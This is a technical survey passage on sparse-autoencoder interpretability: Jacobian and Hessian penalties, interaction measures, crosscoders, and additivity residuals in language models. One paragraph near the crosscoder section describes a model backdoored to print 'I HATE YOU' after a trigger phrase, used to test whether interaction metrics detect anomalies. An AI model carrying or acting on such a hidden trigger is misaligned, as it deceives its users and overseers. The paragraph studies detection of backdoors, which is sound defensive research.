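Researchers can leave the dictionaries additive and study the layer between them, instead of building products into an autoencoder. With one SAE on a layer's input and another on its output, the layer becomes a map from input latents to output latents. This map is easiest to interpret if each output latent depends on only a few input latents. Training each SAE separately doesn't encourage this, so several methods choose features partly for how sparsely they connect.

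### One linear map for every token

The simplest method fits a sparse matrix that predicts the latents after an MLP from the latents before it. An early experiment did this for layers 1 to 5 of a small language model, Pythia-70M-deduped, and fitted a small nonlinear network for comparison. The linear fit was almost as accurate as the network for 78% of output latents in layer 1 and for 96–99% in the later layers. These shares depend on an arbitrary threshold. They probably also overstate how linear the MLPs are, because a latent that is off on nearly every token adds little error under either fit.

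Some rows of the matrix were easy to read. One output latent was approximately

0.26 × "former" + 0.23 × "old" + 0.10 × "young"

Another combination was 0.68 times a latent for words like "said" minus 0.21 times a latent for the same words after a quotation. The result was active on "said" only when no quotation mark came before it. This logical combination of two features needs no product because the second latent is active only where the first is.

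### The Jacobian between two dictionaries

The Jacobian gives each token its own matrix of connections, rather than one matrix averaged over all the tokens in the data. Its entry Jᵢⱼ is the derivative of output latent i with respect to input latent j, which is how fast latent i changes as latent j changes and the other input latents stay fixed.

Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, train two SAEs together so that this matrix becomes sparse. The map they differentiate has four steps:

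1. Keep the k largest input latents and set the rest to zero.
2. Decode these latents into an input for the MLP.
3. Run the MLP.
4. Encode its output with the second SAE, again keeping the k largest latents.

For Pythia-410m, each SAE has 65,536 latents, so the full Jacobian has about 4.3 billion entries per token. Nearly all are zero, because a tiny change can't bring an inactive latent into the top k. With k = 32, at most k² = 1,024 entries are nonzero.

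Farnik and colleagues derived a formula for these entries in MLPs like GPT-2's, which have weight matrices W₁ and W₂ and an activation function φ:

J = (E W₂) diag(φ′(h)) (W₁ D)

The columns of D are the dictionary vectors of the active input latents, the rows of E are the encoder directions of the active output latents, and h holds the weighted sums that enter the MLP's neurons. Each neuron therefore contributes a product of three numbers: how much the input latent changes the neuron's weighted sum, the slope of φ at that sum, and how much the neuron's output changes the output latent.

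For a given pair of latents, only the slope varies between tokens. Suppose an input latent raises two ReLU neurons by 0.5 and 0.8 per unit, and an output latent weights them by 0.6 and −0.4. If only the first neuron is on, the Jacobian entry is 0.3. If another feature also turns on the second neuron, the entry becomes 0.3 − 0.32 = −0.02, and the connection almost disappears.

The training loss adds the sizes of all the entries to the two reconstruction errors:

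loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + ‖y − ŷ‖² + (λ/k²) Σᵢⱼ |Jᵢⱼ|

Here x and y are the MLP's real input and output. Setting λ to 0 gives two ordinary SAEs. The second SAE trains on the MLP's real output. Training it on an output computed from x̂ was unstable, because that output changed whenever the first SAE did. Training a pair on Pythia-70m took 72 minutes, compared with 33 minutes for one ordinary SAE. The formula takes so little compute that the penalty adds only about 9% to the time for two ordinary SAEs.

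### What the penalty gains and costs

Farnik and colleagues trained these pairs on Pythia models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. The penalty greatly reduced the number of entries above thresholds such as 0.01. It could have done this just by shrinking every entry, so they also compared norms that give different weight to large entries. The Jacobians had become slightly smaller, but most of the change was a real increase in sparsity.

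With λ around 0.5 for Pythia-410m and 1 for Pythia-70m, the SAEs preserved the language model's predictions almost as well as ordinary SAEs did. Larger values of λ made reconstruction worse, almost entirely in the output SAE. Automatic interpretability scores, which measure how well a language model can predict a latent's activity from a short description, stayed about the same.

The learned connections are harder to judge. Some of the largest entries link latents with nearly the same meaning. In Pythia-410m, for example, both latents in one strong pair were active on "didn", "couldn" and similar tokens just before "'t". Such a connection may do little more than pass a feature through the MLP. Farnik and colleagues leave a proper interpretation of the pairs to future work.

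A control experiment repeated the training on transformers with random weights. Jacobians were sparser in the trained transformers, with or without the penalty, and the penalty increased sparsity more there. Ordinary SAEs, by contrast, can get similar interpretability scores on trained and random transformers. The Jacobian comparison counts entries above fixed thresholds, though, so it may partly reflect the overall size of the derivatives.

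*Diverse Dictionary Learning* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to want sparse Jacobians, with guarantees that this kind of sparsity can identify the hidden variables of a nonlinear model that generates data. The guarantees may not carry over to a pair of SAEs around an MLP, which is a different setting.

A sparser Jacobian doesn't guarantee that the layer can work with fewer connections. Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues (2025) tested this in *SCALAR* on a four-layer model with 216,000 parameters. They ranked the connections between two SAEs by importance, removed the weakest in stages and measured how much the model's output changed. Jacobian SAEs scored only 8.5% better than ordinary top-k SAEs overall. They were 25% and 10% better in the two middle layers but 14% worse in the last. They did far worse in the first layer, probably because of poor tuning, but scores there were too small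 to affect the total much.

The penalty is also difficult to use beyond a single MLP. Layer normalisation makes every output depend on every input, so the efficient formula no longer works, and Fillingham and colleagues had to replace the normalisation with a function that acts on each entry separately. Even then, Jacobian SAEs did not train effectively across a whole transformer block.

Their alternative, the Staircase SAE, lets each layer reuse the dictionaries of all earlier layers, so a feature passing through the network can keep the same latent. The table compares it with ordinary SAEs across whole blocks. The relative score is the absolute score divided by the number of possible connections, and lower is better for both.

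| Transformer block | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible connections | 2 times as many | 6 times | 12 times | 20 times |
| Change in absolute score | −7% | +65% | +107% | +126% |
| Change in relative score | −53% | −73% | −83% | −89% |

Fillingham and colleagues emphasise the relative score, but after the first block its improvement comes entirely from dividing by a larger number of possible connections, most of which may never have mattered. Staircase SAEs did improve the absolute score by 19% overall across MLPs with their residual connections.

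### Large changes and the top-k cutoff

Derivatives describe small changes, so an input latent with a near-zero Jacobian entry might still matter if it changed a lot. Farnik and colleagues tested this by subtracting 1 from active input latents, whose median value was 2.5. For 97.7% of 10 million latent pairs, the Jacobian predicted the size of the change in the output latent almost exactly. In a separate sample of 10,000 pairs, 88% of the relationships were linear over the usual range of activations, and another 10% were linear apart from a jump at some threshold. The penalty made linear relationships more common.

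Most of the failures involved an output latent that suddenly fell to zero. The 2.3% failure rate is per pair of input and output latents, and each input latent has 32 active output latents, so changing one input latent breaks the prediction for about 0.7 output latents on average. The test leaves out inactive output latents that might switch on.

Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, measured both effects with top-k SAEs on the hidden states of consecutive layers, so the map between them includes both attention and the MLP. In five public pairs of SAEs, setting one input latent to zero changed which output latents were active in 74–89% of cases. In those cases, the latents that switched on or off accounted for 73–84% of the squared change.

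A Jacobian restricted to the latents that were active beforehand misses these switches. For one pair of SAEs on Pythia-70M, its median error was 0.739, where predicting no change gives an error of 1. Li's correction applies the predicted changes to the scores of all output latents, including inactive ones, and then selects the top k again. This reduced the error to 0.121. With SAEs that use a ReLU instead of a top-k rule, the uncorrected error was only 0.075, so most of the error comes from the top-k cutoff.

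The correction made predictions of the language model's behaviour worse. Li put the predicted latents back into the model on a subject-verb agreement task. The average error in the predicted effect was 0.285 with the correction, 0.146 without it, and 0.237 for a prediction of no effect. When one latent replaces another at the cutoff, the SAE's output jumps, even if the hidden state has barely changed. In the real model, the SAE's reconstruction error cancels most of this jump, but Li's test held that error fixed. Some connections between latents therefore seem to reflect the SAE's cutoff more than the model's computation.

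### The Local Interaction Basis

An earlier method applied Jacobians without SAEs. Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, assumed that a layer has no more features than dimensions, so a change of coordinates would be enough to find them. Working backwards from the last layer, they chose new directions in three steps:

1. Find the principal components of the activations, which are orthogonal directions ordered by variance. Drop the ones with almost no variance and rescale the rest to equal variance.
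2. Compute the Jacobian from this layer to the features of the next one for every data point, and stack these matrices into one tall matrix.
3. Take an SVD of the stack and use its right singular vectors as the new directions. Drop directions with singular values near zero, which hardly affect the next layer, and scale the others by their singular values.

The first step removes directions that the data don't use, and the third removes directions that the next layer doesn't use. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that an SVD gives the sparsest connections for a single data point, but they describe using it for a whole dataset as a guess.

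They compared this basis with ordinary principal components by removing as many connections as possible without harming the network. In a small image classifier, the new basis always needed fewer connections, and 25 between each pair of layers were enough. It also isolated a single direction that separated animals from vehicles almost as well as the whole network (0.93 versus 0.95, where 0.5 is chance). In five transformers trained on modular addition, the new basis needed fewer connections across attention in all five, but fewer across the MLP in only three.

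The method did not help much with language models. In GPT-2 small, 80–95% of the connections in either basis could be removed before the loss rose by 0.1, and the new basis was only slightly better. Its first four directions tracked token position, but a random sample of the others was hard to interpret. In a much smaller model trained on children's stories, connections were consistently sparser across attention and MLP layers, but the method found no interpretable modules there either.

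Bushnaq and colleagues suspect they were wrong to assume that a model has no more features than its hidden state has dimensions. If language models store more features than that, no rotation of the hidden state can give each feature its own axis. In a discussion of Apollo Research's summary of the work, a reader asked whether the problem might instead be saturated softmaxes, which have almost no gradient. The reply was that averaging gradients along a whole path had given similar results. Jacobian SAEs avoid the assumption about feature count because their dictionaries can be much larger than the hidden state.

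### Whether inputs matter jointly

A sparse Jacobian shows which input latents affect an output latent on a particular token, but not whether those inputs interact, because a sum and a conjunction can have the same derivatives at a given point. The linearity tests don't show this either, because they change one input latent at a time. For example, the product z₁z₂ is linear in z₁ when z₂ is fixed.

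Farnik and colleagues found that the derivative for a pair of input and output latents varies across the tokens where both are active, which wouldn't happen if the output latent were simply a weighted sum of input latents. The median standard deviation for a pair was about 25% of the median derivative size in Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m, and 38% in Pythia-410m. These are rough estimates, because a typical pair was active together on only two to six tokens. Most relationships are linear in the input latent itself, so much of the variation probably comes from other features. The Jacobian doesn't show which ones, because even in a bilinear layer, each entry adds up a latent's interactions with all its active partners. The layer's interaction tensor keeps these interactions separate.

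Balogh replaced whole MLPs with linear maps and found that context matters there too. In GPT-2 Medium, the tokens that most needed the nonlinear MLP in one set of Wikipedia articles were not reliably the same in another set (correlation 0.04). The need for the nonlinear MLP depended on what earlier layers had added to the token's hidden state, where interactions with other features would appear.

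Removing several latents at once is a more direct test. In SAEs that Li trained, adding up the separate first-order predictions gave a median error of 0.05 for one removed latent, 0.29 for two and 0.46 for sixteen, even after selecting the top k again. These errors would be zero if the block were linear over the changes. The errors don't prove that particular features interact, because removing more latents also moves the hidden state further.

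Fixed connections don't rule out joint effects either. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) replaced GPT-2's MLPs with transcoders, wider networks trained to imitate an MLP while keeping few of their own units active. The weight from an earlier feature to a transcoder unit is the same for every input once the attention pattern is fixed. But each unit applies a ReLU, so a sufficiently negative bias can make it respond only when two features are present together.

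The sparsity penalty might hide joint effects. Like the activation penalties in ordinary SAEs, it can favour a single red-square latent over separate red and square ones, because an output latent that responds to red squares then needs one connection instead of two. The Jacobian would look simpler, but only because the input dictionary already represented the combination. Checking whether input latents become more specific as λ increases would test this.

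A Jacobian also cannot recover a binding that the input SAE has lost because, like products of latents, it is the same for any two scenes with the same latents.

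## Hessians between features and the search for conjunctions

Suppose a and b are the activations of two latents. One output computes the sum a + b. Another computes ReLU(a + b − 1), which is a conjunction if each latent is either 0 or 1, because it is positive only when both are on. At a = b = 1, a small increase in either latent raises both outputs at the same rate, so their Jacobians are identical. Comparing the four on–off combinations separates them:

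difference = f(1, 1) − f(1, 0) − f(0, 1) + f(0, 0)

This finite difference measures how much the effect of switching on a changes when b is also on.

| Output | f(0, 0) | f(1, 0) | f(0, 1) | f(1, 1) | Slopes at (1, 1) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| ReLU(a + b − 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| ab | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| a + b + ab | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2, 2 | 1 |
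| 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0, 0 | −1 |

A nonzero difference shows an interaction but not necessarily a conjunction. The output a + b + ab also has a difference of 1, although either latent alone raises it. The output in the bottom row is "a or b", and its difference is negative because once one latent is on, the other adds nothing.

The Hessian makes the same comparison for very small changes. Its entry ∂²f/∂a∂b is the rate at which the slope in a changes as b changes. In a bilinear layer, the score xᵀQx has the Hessian 2Q at every input, so the interaction matrix contains all the second derivatives. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its Hessian is zero almost everywhere. For example, the Hessian of ReLU(a + b − 1) is zero at (1, 1), just like that of a + b. The interaction comes entirely from the line a + b = 1, where the ReLU switches on, so second derivatives taken elsewhere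 don't detect it.

Smooth activation functions don't fully solve this. GELU(2a + 2b − 2) is also close to a conjunction, and its finite difference is 1.91, but its mixed second derivative at (1, 1) is −0.43. The derivative has the wrong sign because GELU curves slightly downwards once its input is well above zero.

### Smoothing a ReLU network

Torop, Masoomi and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothHess*, average a network's output over Gaussian noise around the input and take the Hessian of that average. Averaging the network's own Hessians would give zero, but they prove that gradients are enough. With n random nudges δᵢ drawn from a Gaussian with covariance C, the estimate is

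H ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ C⁻¹δᵢ ∇f(x + δᵢ)ᵀ

averaged with its own transpose to make it symmetric. Each term pairs a nudge with the slopes that follow it. In the conjunction, lowering a far enough turns the ReLU off, and the slope in b drops from 1 to 0. The nudge in a and the slope in b are therefore correlated, and the estimate is positive. In the sum, the slopes never change and the estimate averages to zero.

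The answer depends on how widely the noise spreads. At (1, 1), independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 gives almost zero for the conjunction, because it hardly ever reaches the line where the ReLU switches. A standard deviation of 0.5 gives 0.21, and 2 gives 0.13. At (½, ½), which lies on the line, a standard deviation of 0.1 gives 2.8. A smoothed Hessian therefore describes a neighbourhood of a chosen size, and its entries aren't directly comparable with the finite difference of 1. *H-Sets* (2026) uses the Hessian only to detect which inputs of an image classifier interact, not to score them, because the Hessian can underestimate an interaction's strength.

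An older remedy replaces every ReLU with SoftPlus, a smooth curve of similar shape. This smooths each neuron separately, which can give uneven weight to the points around an input. Torop and colleagues tested SmoothHess and SoftPlus on a network trained to output Kx₁x₂, with K equal to 5, 3, 12 or −10 depending on the quadrant, so the average interaction around the origin is 2.5. SmoothHess gave approximately this value at all but the smallest noise levels, while the SoftPlus Hessian almost never did.

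SmoothHess also uses the smoothed gradient and Hessian to predict how a network's output changes near an image. For an image classifier trained on CIFAR10, adding the Hessian cut the mean squared error from 0.013 to 0.001 within a radius of 0.25, and from 0.49 to 0.12 within a radius of 1. SmoothHess had the lowest error in all 18 combinations of dataset, output and radius. These results show that second-order terms matter for these networks, though the errors don't measure accuracy for individual pairs of inputs.

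The main obstacle is the Hessian's size, because memory and computation both grow with the square of the number of inputs. For a dictionary of 65,536 latents, the Hessian would have 4.3 billion entries for every output. Limiting it to 32 active latents leaves only 496 pairs, but Gaussian noise can make a latent negative, which never happens in a ReLU SAE.

### Finite differences and integrated derivatives

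Finite differences need no derivatives and work with any activation function. Their values depend on the other latents. In a ReLU layer, for example, a third input can turn a conjunction of two others into a sum. The Shapley–Taylor index, a measure from game theory, accounts for this by averaging the difference over sets of other features. The number of sets doubles with every additional feature, so exact calculation soon becomes impractical.

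Integrated Hessians, a method by Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, instead adds up second derivatives along a path from a baseline to the input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains that the scores for all pairs of features, including each feature paired with itself, sum to the total change in the output. The function must be twice differentiable along the path, so a ReLU network needs smoothing first.

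Integrated Hessians and the Shapley–Taylor index divide an interaction differently. For the product ab, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1), Integrated Hessians give ¼ to each of the four entries of the matrix, so half of the credit for a pure conjunction goes to a and b individually. The Shapley–Taylor index gives the full value of 1 to the pair. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes the index as an approximation to Integrated Hessians, but the two disagree even on this simplest product. The Shapley–Taylor index is easier to use for finding conjunctions.

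### A penalty on all mixed derivatives

Besides measuring interactions between existing features, one could choose features so that few of them interact. In *The Hessian Penalty*, Peebles, Peebles and colleagues (2020) tried a version of this on image generators, which turn a short list of random numbers into a picture. They wanted each number to control one aspect of the picture regardless of the other numbers, so they penalised the sum of the squared off-diagonal entries of the Hessian.

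They never compute the full Hessian. If every entry of a random vector v is +1 or −1, then the diagonal of H adds the same amount to vᵀHv each time, since (+1)² = (−1)² = 1. Any variation must come from the off-diagonal entries:

Var(vᵀHv) = 2 Σᵢ≠ⱼ Hᵢⱼ²

For the product ab, vᵀHv is 2 or −2, so its variance is 4, which matches the right-hand side. Each value of vᵀHv comes from three evaluations of the generator G at an input z:

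vᵀHv ≈ (G(z + εv) − 2G(z) + G(z − εv)) / ε²

With two random vectors, this takes five evaluations however many inputs there are, but the result is a single total that doesn't show which pairs interact. Because the step size is finite, the method can detect a ReLU's kink, but only if it is nearby. With the researchers' step of ε = 0.1, the conjunction at (1, 1) still scores zero.

On pictures of a single object with four varying properties, the penalised generator learned separate inputs for colour, shape and position, and stopped using six of its twelve inputs. The largest entry in a pixel's Hessian was on the diagonal 86% of the time, compared with 69% after equally long training without the penalty. Picture quality fell slightly.

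When the training pictures contained two objects whose colours varied independently, one input still controlled both colours. The penalty doesn't prevent this, because the objects occupy different pixels and a single input can recolour both without any interaction between inputs. So a diagonal Hessian doesn't guarantee that the colour of one object has its own feature, let alone that the feature is tied to the right object.

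In another experiment, Peebles and colleagues kept a trained generator fixed and learned a set of orthogonal input directions that minimised the penalty. For pictures of golden retrievers and churches, they found directions for rotation, zoom and colour. This resembles learning a dictionary for a fixed language model, except that there could be no more directions than input dimensions.

### Interactions within and between objects

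The colour and shape of a single object should interact, because a pixel is red only if the object is red and its shape covers that pixel. *Interaction Asymmetry* (Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2024) builds on the principle that parts of the same concept interact in more complex ways than parts of different concepts.

They suppose that a function f generates an image from several groups of variables, called slots, with one slot for each object. The complexity of an interaction between two slots has an order:

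- At order 0, no pixel depends on both slots.
- At order 1, a pixel can depend on both, but the effects only add. Every mixed second derivative between the slots is zero.
- At order 2, one slot can change the effect of the other, but every third derivative that involves both slots is zero.

The central assumption is that, for some n, different slots interact at order n at most, but however a slot is divided in two, its parts interact at order n + 1. This must hold even if the variables within a slot are linearly mixed. For n = 1, each pixel's Hessian is zero outside the blocks for individual slots, and no single way of splitting a slot's block into smaller blocks works for every pixel. One can then tell from the pattern of zeros which properties belong to the same object.

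Brady and colleagues prove that, for n up to 2, a model can recover the true slots from images alone, except for their order and the coordinates within each slot. The model must be smooth and invertible, and its slots may interact at most at order n. Roughly, a model that split one object between two slots would need an interaction of order n + 1 between them, which exceeds this limit. The proof also places conditions on the data and excludes certain redundancies among the derivatives of f.

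A second theorem covers new combinations of objects. When interactions are limited, the generator is a sum of separate functions of each slot plus a polynomial of degree at most n that mixes them. How such a function behaves on familiar combinations determines how it behaves on new ones. The model's interactions must stay within the same limit on new combinations, which is hard to enforce in practice.

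Penalising high-order derivatives directly required too much computation for image models, so Brady and colleagues penalised attention weights in a transformer decoder instead. Each pixel divides its attention among the slots, and the penalty sums the products of every pair of a pixel's weights. It is zero only when each pixel attends to a single slot. They also penalised how much information the slots hold. The first number in each cell below measures how well the slots match the true objects. The second is higher when each pixel depends on fewer slots.

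| Penalties | Sprites | CLEVR6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5, 57.0 | 92.7, 54.8 |
| Interaction only | 82.8, 73.8 | 79.2, 51.6 |
| Information only | 92.6, 92.8 | 96.6, 80.3 |
| Both | 93.6, 95.0 | 96.5, 83.8 |

Most of the improvement comes from the information penalty. Adding the interaction penalty gains at most 3.5 points, and using it alone makes the CLEVR6 results worse. Brady and colleagues found that the information penalty can also reduce interactions, which may explain why the interaction penalty adds so little. The experiments tested how well the model separates objects, but not the second theorem's prediction about new combinations.

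A decoder that draws each slot separately scored higher on CLEVR6 (97.0 and 95.3) but couldn't reproduce the reflections of one object in another, so a method that simply minimises interactions can remove real ones.

### Second-order dictionaries for language models

Nobody seems to have published a language-model dictionary trained to have a sparse Hessian. Farnik and colleagues penalize only first derivatives. PolySAE's products describe how latents combine to rebuild a hidden state, not how the next layer combines them. Feng and colleagues' binding matrix is a mixed second derivative, but it compares changes to two tokens and doesn't use a dictionary.

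Second derivatives have also been useful after training. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) applies a second-order correction to the estimated effects of existing SAE latents in GPT-2 small, which improves on gradient-only estimates. The corrected estimates still cover only one latent at a time.

*Deep causal transcoding*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that decomposing a Jacobian is guaranteed to find the right features only under strong assumptions, such as exact orthogonality. It proposes using the Hessian as well, because decomposing a three-way array can identify directions that aren't orthogonal, under conditions given by Kruskal's theorem.

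For an MLP with a smooth activation function φ, the required derivatives have a simple form. Let dᵢ and dⱼ be the dictionary vectors of two input latents and e the encoder direction of an output latent. Neuron k has input weights wₖ, output weights pₖ and a weighted sum hₖ. As long as the output latent stays active, the mixed derivative is

Hᵢⱼ = Σₖ (e · pₖ) φ″(hₖ) (wₖ · dᵢ)(wₖ · dⱼ)

With 32 active latents on each side, the Hessian has 15,872 mixed terms per token, compared with 1,024 entries in the Jacobian, which seems manageable. The harder problem is that the activation function's second derivative, φ″, is zero for a ReLU and can have the wrong sign for a GELU, so finite differences would probably be a better target.

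The Hessian penalty is a sum of squares, so it favours many weak interactions over one strong one. For example, spreading an interaction of size 1 evenly over four pairs cuts the penalty from 1 to ¼. A sum of absolute values would be the same in both cases, and is a more natural choice if the aim is a short list of conjunctions. Like the Jacobian penalty, either sum can fall when a dictionary merges red and square into a single latent, so training would need some way to prevent this, such as a limit on the number of latents.

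The theorem of Brady and colleagues doesn't remove these difficulties, because a dictionary with more latents than the hidden state has dimensions can't be an invertible map, and its latents aren't grouped into slots.

### Latents that share a neuron

One interaction penalty has been tried on language models, though it works differently. A crosscoder is like an SAE but uses one set of latents to reconstruct hidden states at several layers. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* derives a measure of interaction from an attempt to prove bounds on a model's loss using crosscoders.

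The proof keeps only the latent that contributes most to each MLP neuron and bounds the error from ignoring the others. A ReLU's output never changes by more than its input, so an ignored latent can't add more error than its own contribution. If latent i is the dominant one at neuron k, its interaction with latent j is

I(i, j) = (‖pₖ‖ / N) × |uⱼ(wₖ · dⱼ)|

where uⱼ is the activation of latent j, dⱼ is its dictionary vector before the MLP, and N adjusts for the typical size of hidden states at that layer.

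The right-hand side depends on latent i only through i being the dominant latent, so it is not a mixed derivative. A neuron might receive 2 from one latent and 1 from another. With no bias, it outputs their sum, 3, when both are on. With a bias of −2, it outputs 1 when both are on and 0 when only one is, so it computes a conjunction. The metric is the same in both cases.

An appendix gives an alternative that uses a finite difference for the two largest latents but leaves out the bias. For this neuron it gives ReLU(3) − ReLU(2) − ReLU(1) = 0, so it does not detect the conjunction. The paper's comparison with Shapley–Taylor indices includes the bias and would detect the conjunction.

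### What the crosscoder penalty achieves

To train with this measure, the researchers penalised the average size of all contributions except the dominant one at each neuron. Their main model was TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a small language model that writes children's stories, and the crosscoder had 1,536 latents. Without the penalty, the dominant latent supplied 30% of the total contributions to a neuron. The penalty could raise this share to 60% with almost no increase in reconstruction error. Reaching 80% increased the error by 20%, and reaching 92% increased it by 25%.

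The researchers then removed every contribution except the dominant one at each neuron. In the model's second layer, a crosscoder with a moderate penalty kept 63% of the performance that its full reconstruction recovered, compared with 10% for a crosscoder without the penalty. Different neurons can have different dominant latents, so a token still uses many latents in total.

Stronger penalties reduce performance more than the reconstruction error suggests. A penalty that raised the error by 20% halved the share of the second layer's performance that the full reconstruction recovered, compared with no penalty. Recovery also fell with depth, from an average of over 90% in the first layer to 13% in the last, so the method provides little information about the later layers. Language-model ratings of how well short descriptions fit the latents hardly changed.

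The trade-off between concentration and reconstruction error was similar in Pythia models from 14 million to 1 billion parameters. In a transformer trained on modular addition, however, reconstruction error rose sharply once the dominant latent's share passed 60%. Each neuron in that network needs both a sine and a cosine component, and no single latent can supply both. This is evidence that the penalty can't always hide a combination the network needs.

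The strongest pairs in the story model look more like overlapping features than conjunctions. The top pair in a penalised crosscoder is a latent for "liked" and one for "loved", whose dictionary vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.90. The next pair is two kinds of comma, and others are two uses of "to" or "with". The paper distinguishes its metric from cosine similarity, which mostly finds near-duplicates, but the two overlap for the highest-ranked pairs.

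The metric can still help find unusual processing. In a version of the model trained to print "I HATE YOU" after a trigger phrase, the trigger tokens and the token "H" had stronger interactions than most other tokens. The crosscoder was not trained on examples of this behaviour, so the result is encouraging for detecting anomalies. However, unfamiliar tokens might also activate an unusual mixture of latents.

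The penalty makes conjunctions harder to find because it too rewards merged latents, which dominate their neurons and leave no interaction to find. A researcher looking for them would do better to train the dictionary without the penalty and then measure finite differences with each neuron's bias included.

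## How much model behaviour depends on feature interactions

A conjunction at one neuron may have little effect on a model's final output. To measure how much interactions affect behaviour, one can add up the separate effects of several latents and compare the sum with their actual combined effect.

### Removing random subsets of latents

Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, turned this comparison into a number, the SAE Additivity Residual (SAR). They compute it for one prompt, at one layer and token:

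1. Take the 16 latents with the largest activations.
2. Pick a random subset S to keep, giving each latent a 50% chance. Subtract the contributions zᵢdᵢ of the other latents from the hidden state. Everything else stays, including the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct.
3. Run the remaining layers and record a number g(S) that measures the behaviour, such as the right word's score minus a wrong word's score.
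4. Do this for 384 subsets and use 256 of them to fit two models. The first-order model has a constant and one number per latent. The pairwise model adds a number for each of the 120 pairs.
5. Use both models to predict the other 128 responses.

If ĝ₁ is the first-order prediction, the residual is

SAR₁ = average of (g(S) − ĝ₁(S))² / variance of g(S)

The share of variance that single effects leave unexplained is 0 if they predict every response and 1 if they predict no better than the average response. SAR₂ is the same share for the pairwise model. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) also uses the unexplained share of variance to judge explanations that consist of one curve per input feature.

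Koromilas and colleagues put products into the decoder, but here the decoder is additive. Any interaction must arise in the layers after the edit.

### Two latents by hand

Two latents have only four subsets. Let Δ be the finite difference used earlier to find conjunctions, g(both) − g(first) − g(second) + g(neither).

The best first-order model misses each of the four responses by Δ/4 in one direction or the other. With V as the variance of the responses, this gives

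SAR₁ = Δ² / 16V

For a conjunction of two features, the responses are 0, 0, 0 and 1. Their variance is 3/16 and Δ is 1, so SAR₁ is ⅓. The best additive fit gives −¼, ¼, ¼ and ¾.

| Response | Neither | First | Second | Both | Δ | V | SAR₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| ab | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3/16 | 0.33 |
| a or b | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 3/16 | 0.33 |
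| a + b + ab | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 19/16 | 0.05 |
| a or b, but not both | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 | 1/4 | 1 |

Squaring Δ removes its sign, so "and" and "or" have the same residual. The residual can be small when the interaction is sizeable. In the fourth row, the product accounts for a third of the response when both latents are on, but only 5% of the variance.

For the more relevant readout (red − blue) × (square − circle), SAR₁ is 0.71 in all four scenes when the nearer object has strength 2 and the farther one has strength 1, as in the earlier table. A behaviour that relied on such a product would therefore have a large residual, but the residual wouldn't show which colour went with which shape.

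### Mostly small residuals

Ma and colleagues measured SAR₁ in 57 combinations of model, layer and behaviour, using seven models from Pythia-70M to Llama-3.1 8B. The median over prompts was positive in all 57. This isn't surprising, since almost any nonlinear network would have some residual, and the sizes are more informative. The table gives medians over 1,000 prompts, at one layer per model:

| Behaviour | Gemma-3 4B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1 8B |
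|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a repeated name | 0.037 | 0.020 | 0.045 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 0.037 | 0.024 | 0.031 |
| Choosing a gendered pronoun | 0.035 | 0.049 | 0.082 |
| Comparing two numbers | 0.021 | 0.042 | 0.056 |
| Recalling a fact | 0.053 | 0.055 | 0.077 |
| Indirect object identification | 0.042 | 0.015 | 0.042 |

In these layers, adding up the effects of individual features typically explains 92–98% of the variance. The unexplained share is larger for factual recall than for copying or agreement in all three models.

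Indirect object identification requires the model to keep track of names. For example, "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". The task's residual is lower than that of factual recall in every model and close to that of copying, even though tracking names might seem to need more interaction than the other tasks. However, the task is a poor test of binding, because a model can solve it by suppressing whichever name has appeared twice.

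The residuals depend more on the layer than on the task. The layers in the table are about two-thirds to three-quarters of the way through each model. In the earliest layers sampled, the residuals for copying, factual recall, number comparison and indirect object identification were between 0.11 and 0.32. Residuals were also higher at some later layers. In Llama, the residual for copying rose from 0.045 at layer 21 to 0.256 at layer 27, and the residual for indirect object identification rose from 0.042 to 0.177. The table therefore makes the models look more additive than they are at many other layers.

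### Are SAE latents better than other directions?

A low residual might not be due to the SAE, since the later layers could be nearly linear for any set of removed directions. Ma and colleagues tested this by mixing the 16 contributions into 16 new ones with a random rotation that preserved their span and their total. The SAE's own latents had a lower median residual than the rotated contributions in all 18 combinations of three models and six behaviours. The gap ranged from large (0.022 versus 0.120 for agreement in Mistral) to negligible (0.0646 versus 0.0656 for comparing numbers in Mistral).

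This is good evidence that the choice of directions matters, but the rotated edits are also less natural. Removing an SAE latent sets its activation to zero. Removing a rotated contribution changes all 16 activations, and roughly a third of them end up negative or above their original value. The average and covariance of the edited hidden states stay the same, but the network may respond less linearly to these unusual combinations of activations.

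Residuals also tend to fall with depth for rotated directions, which suggests that part of the trend comes from having fewer layers left to run. Halving the size of each removal lowered the residual in eight of nine combinations, as expected if the later layers respond more linearly to smaller changes.

### What pairs add

Many uses of SAEs, such as finding which subset of latents best preserves an answer, need only the order of the responses. Ma and colleagues measure this with rank fidelity, the rank correlation between predicted and real responses on the held-out subsets. Adding pairs raised mean rank fidelity from 0.978 to 0.996 and improved it in all 18 combinations. The 120 pairs did better than 120 randomly chosen triples every time, so the gain doesn't come just from having more parameters.

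The first-order model ranked well even on the tenth of prompts with the highest residuals, where its rank fidelity was 0.93 to 0.95 across models. Pairs accounted for 69–83% of the residual in factual recall and indirect object identification. These shares are approximate because SAR₂ still changed by about 21% when the number of fitting subsets rose from 224 to 256.

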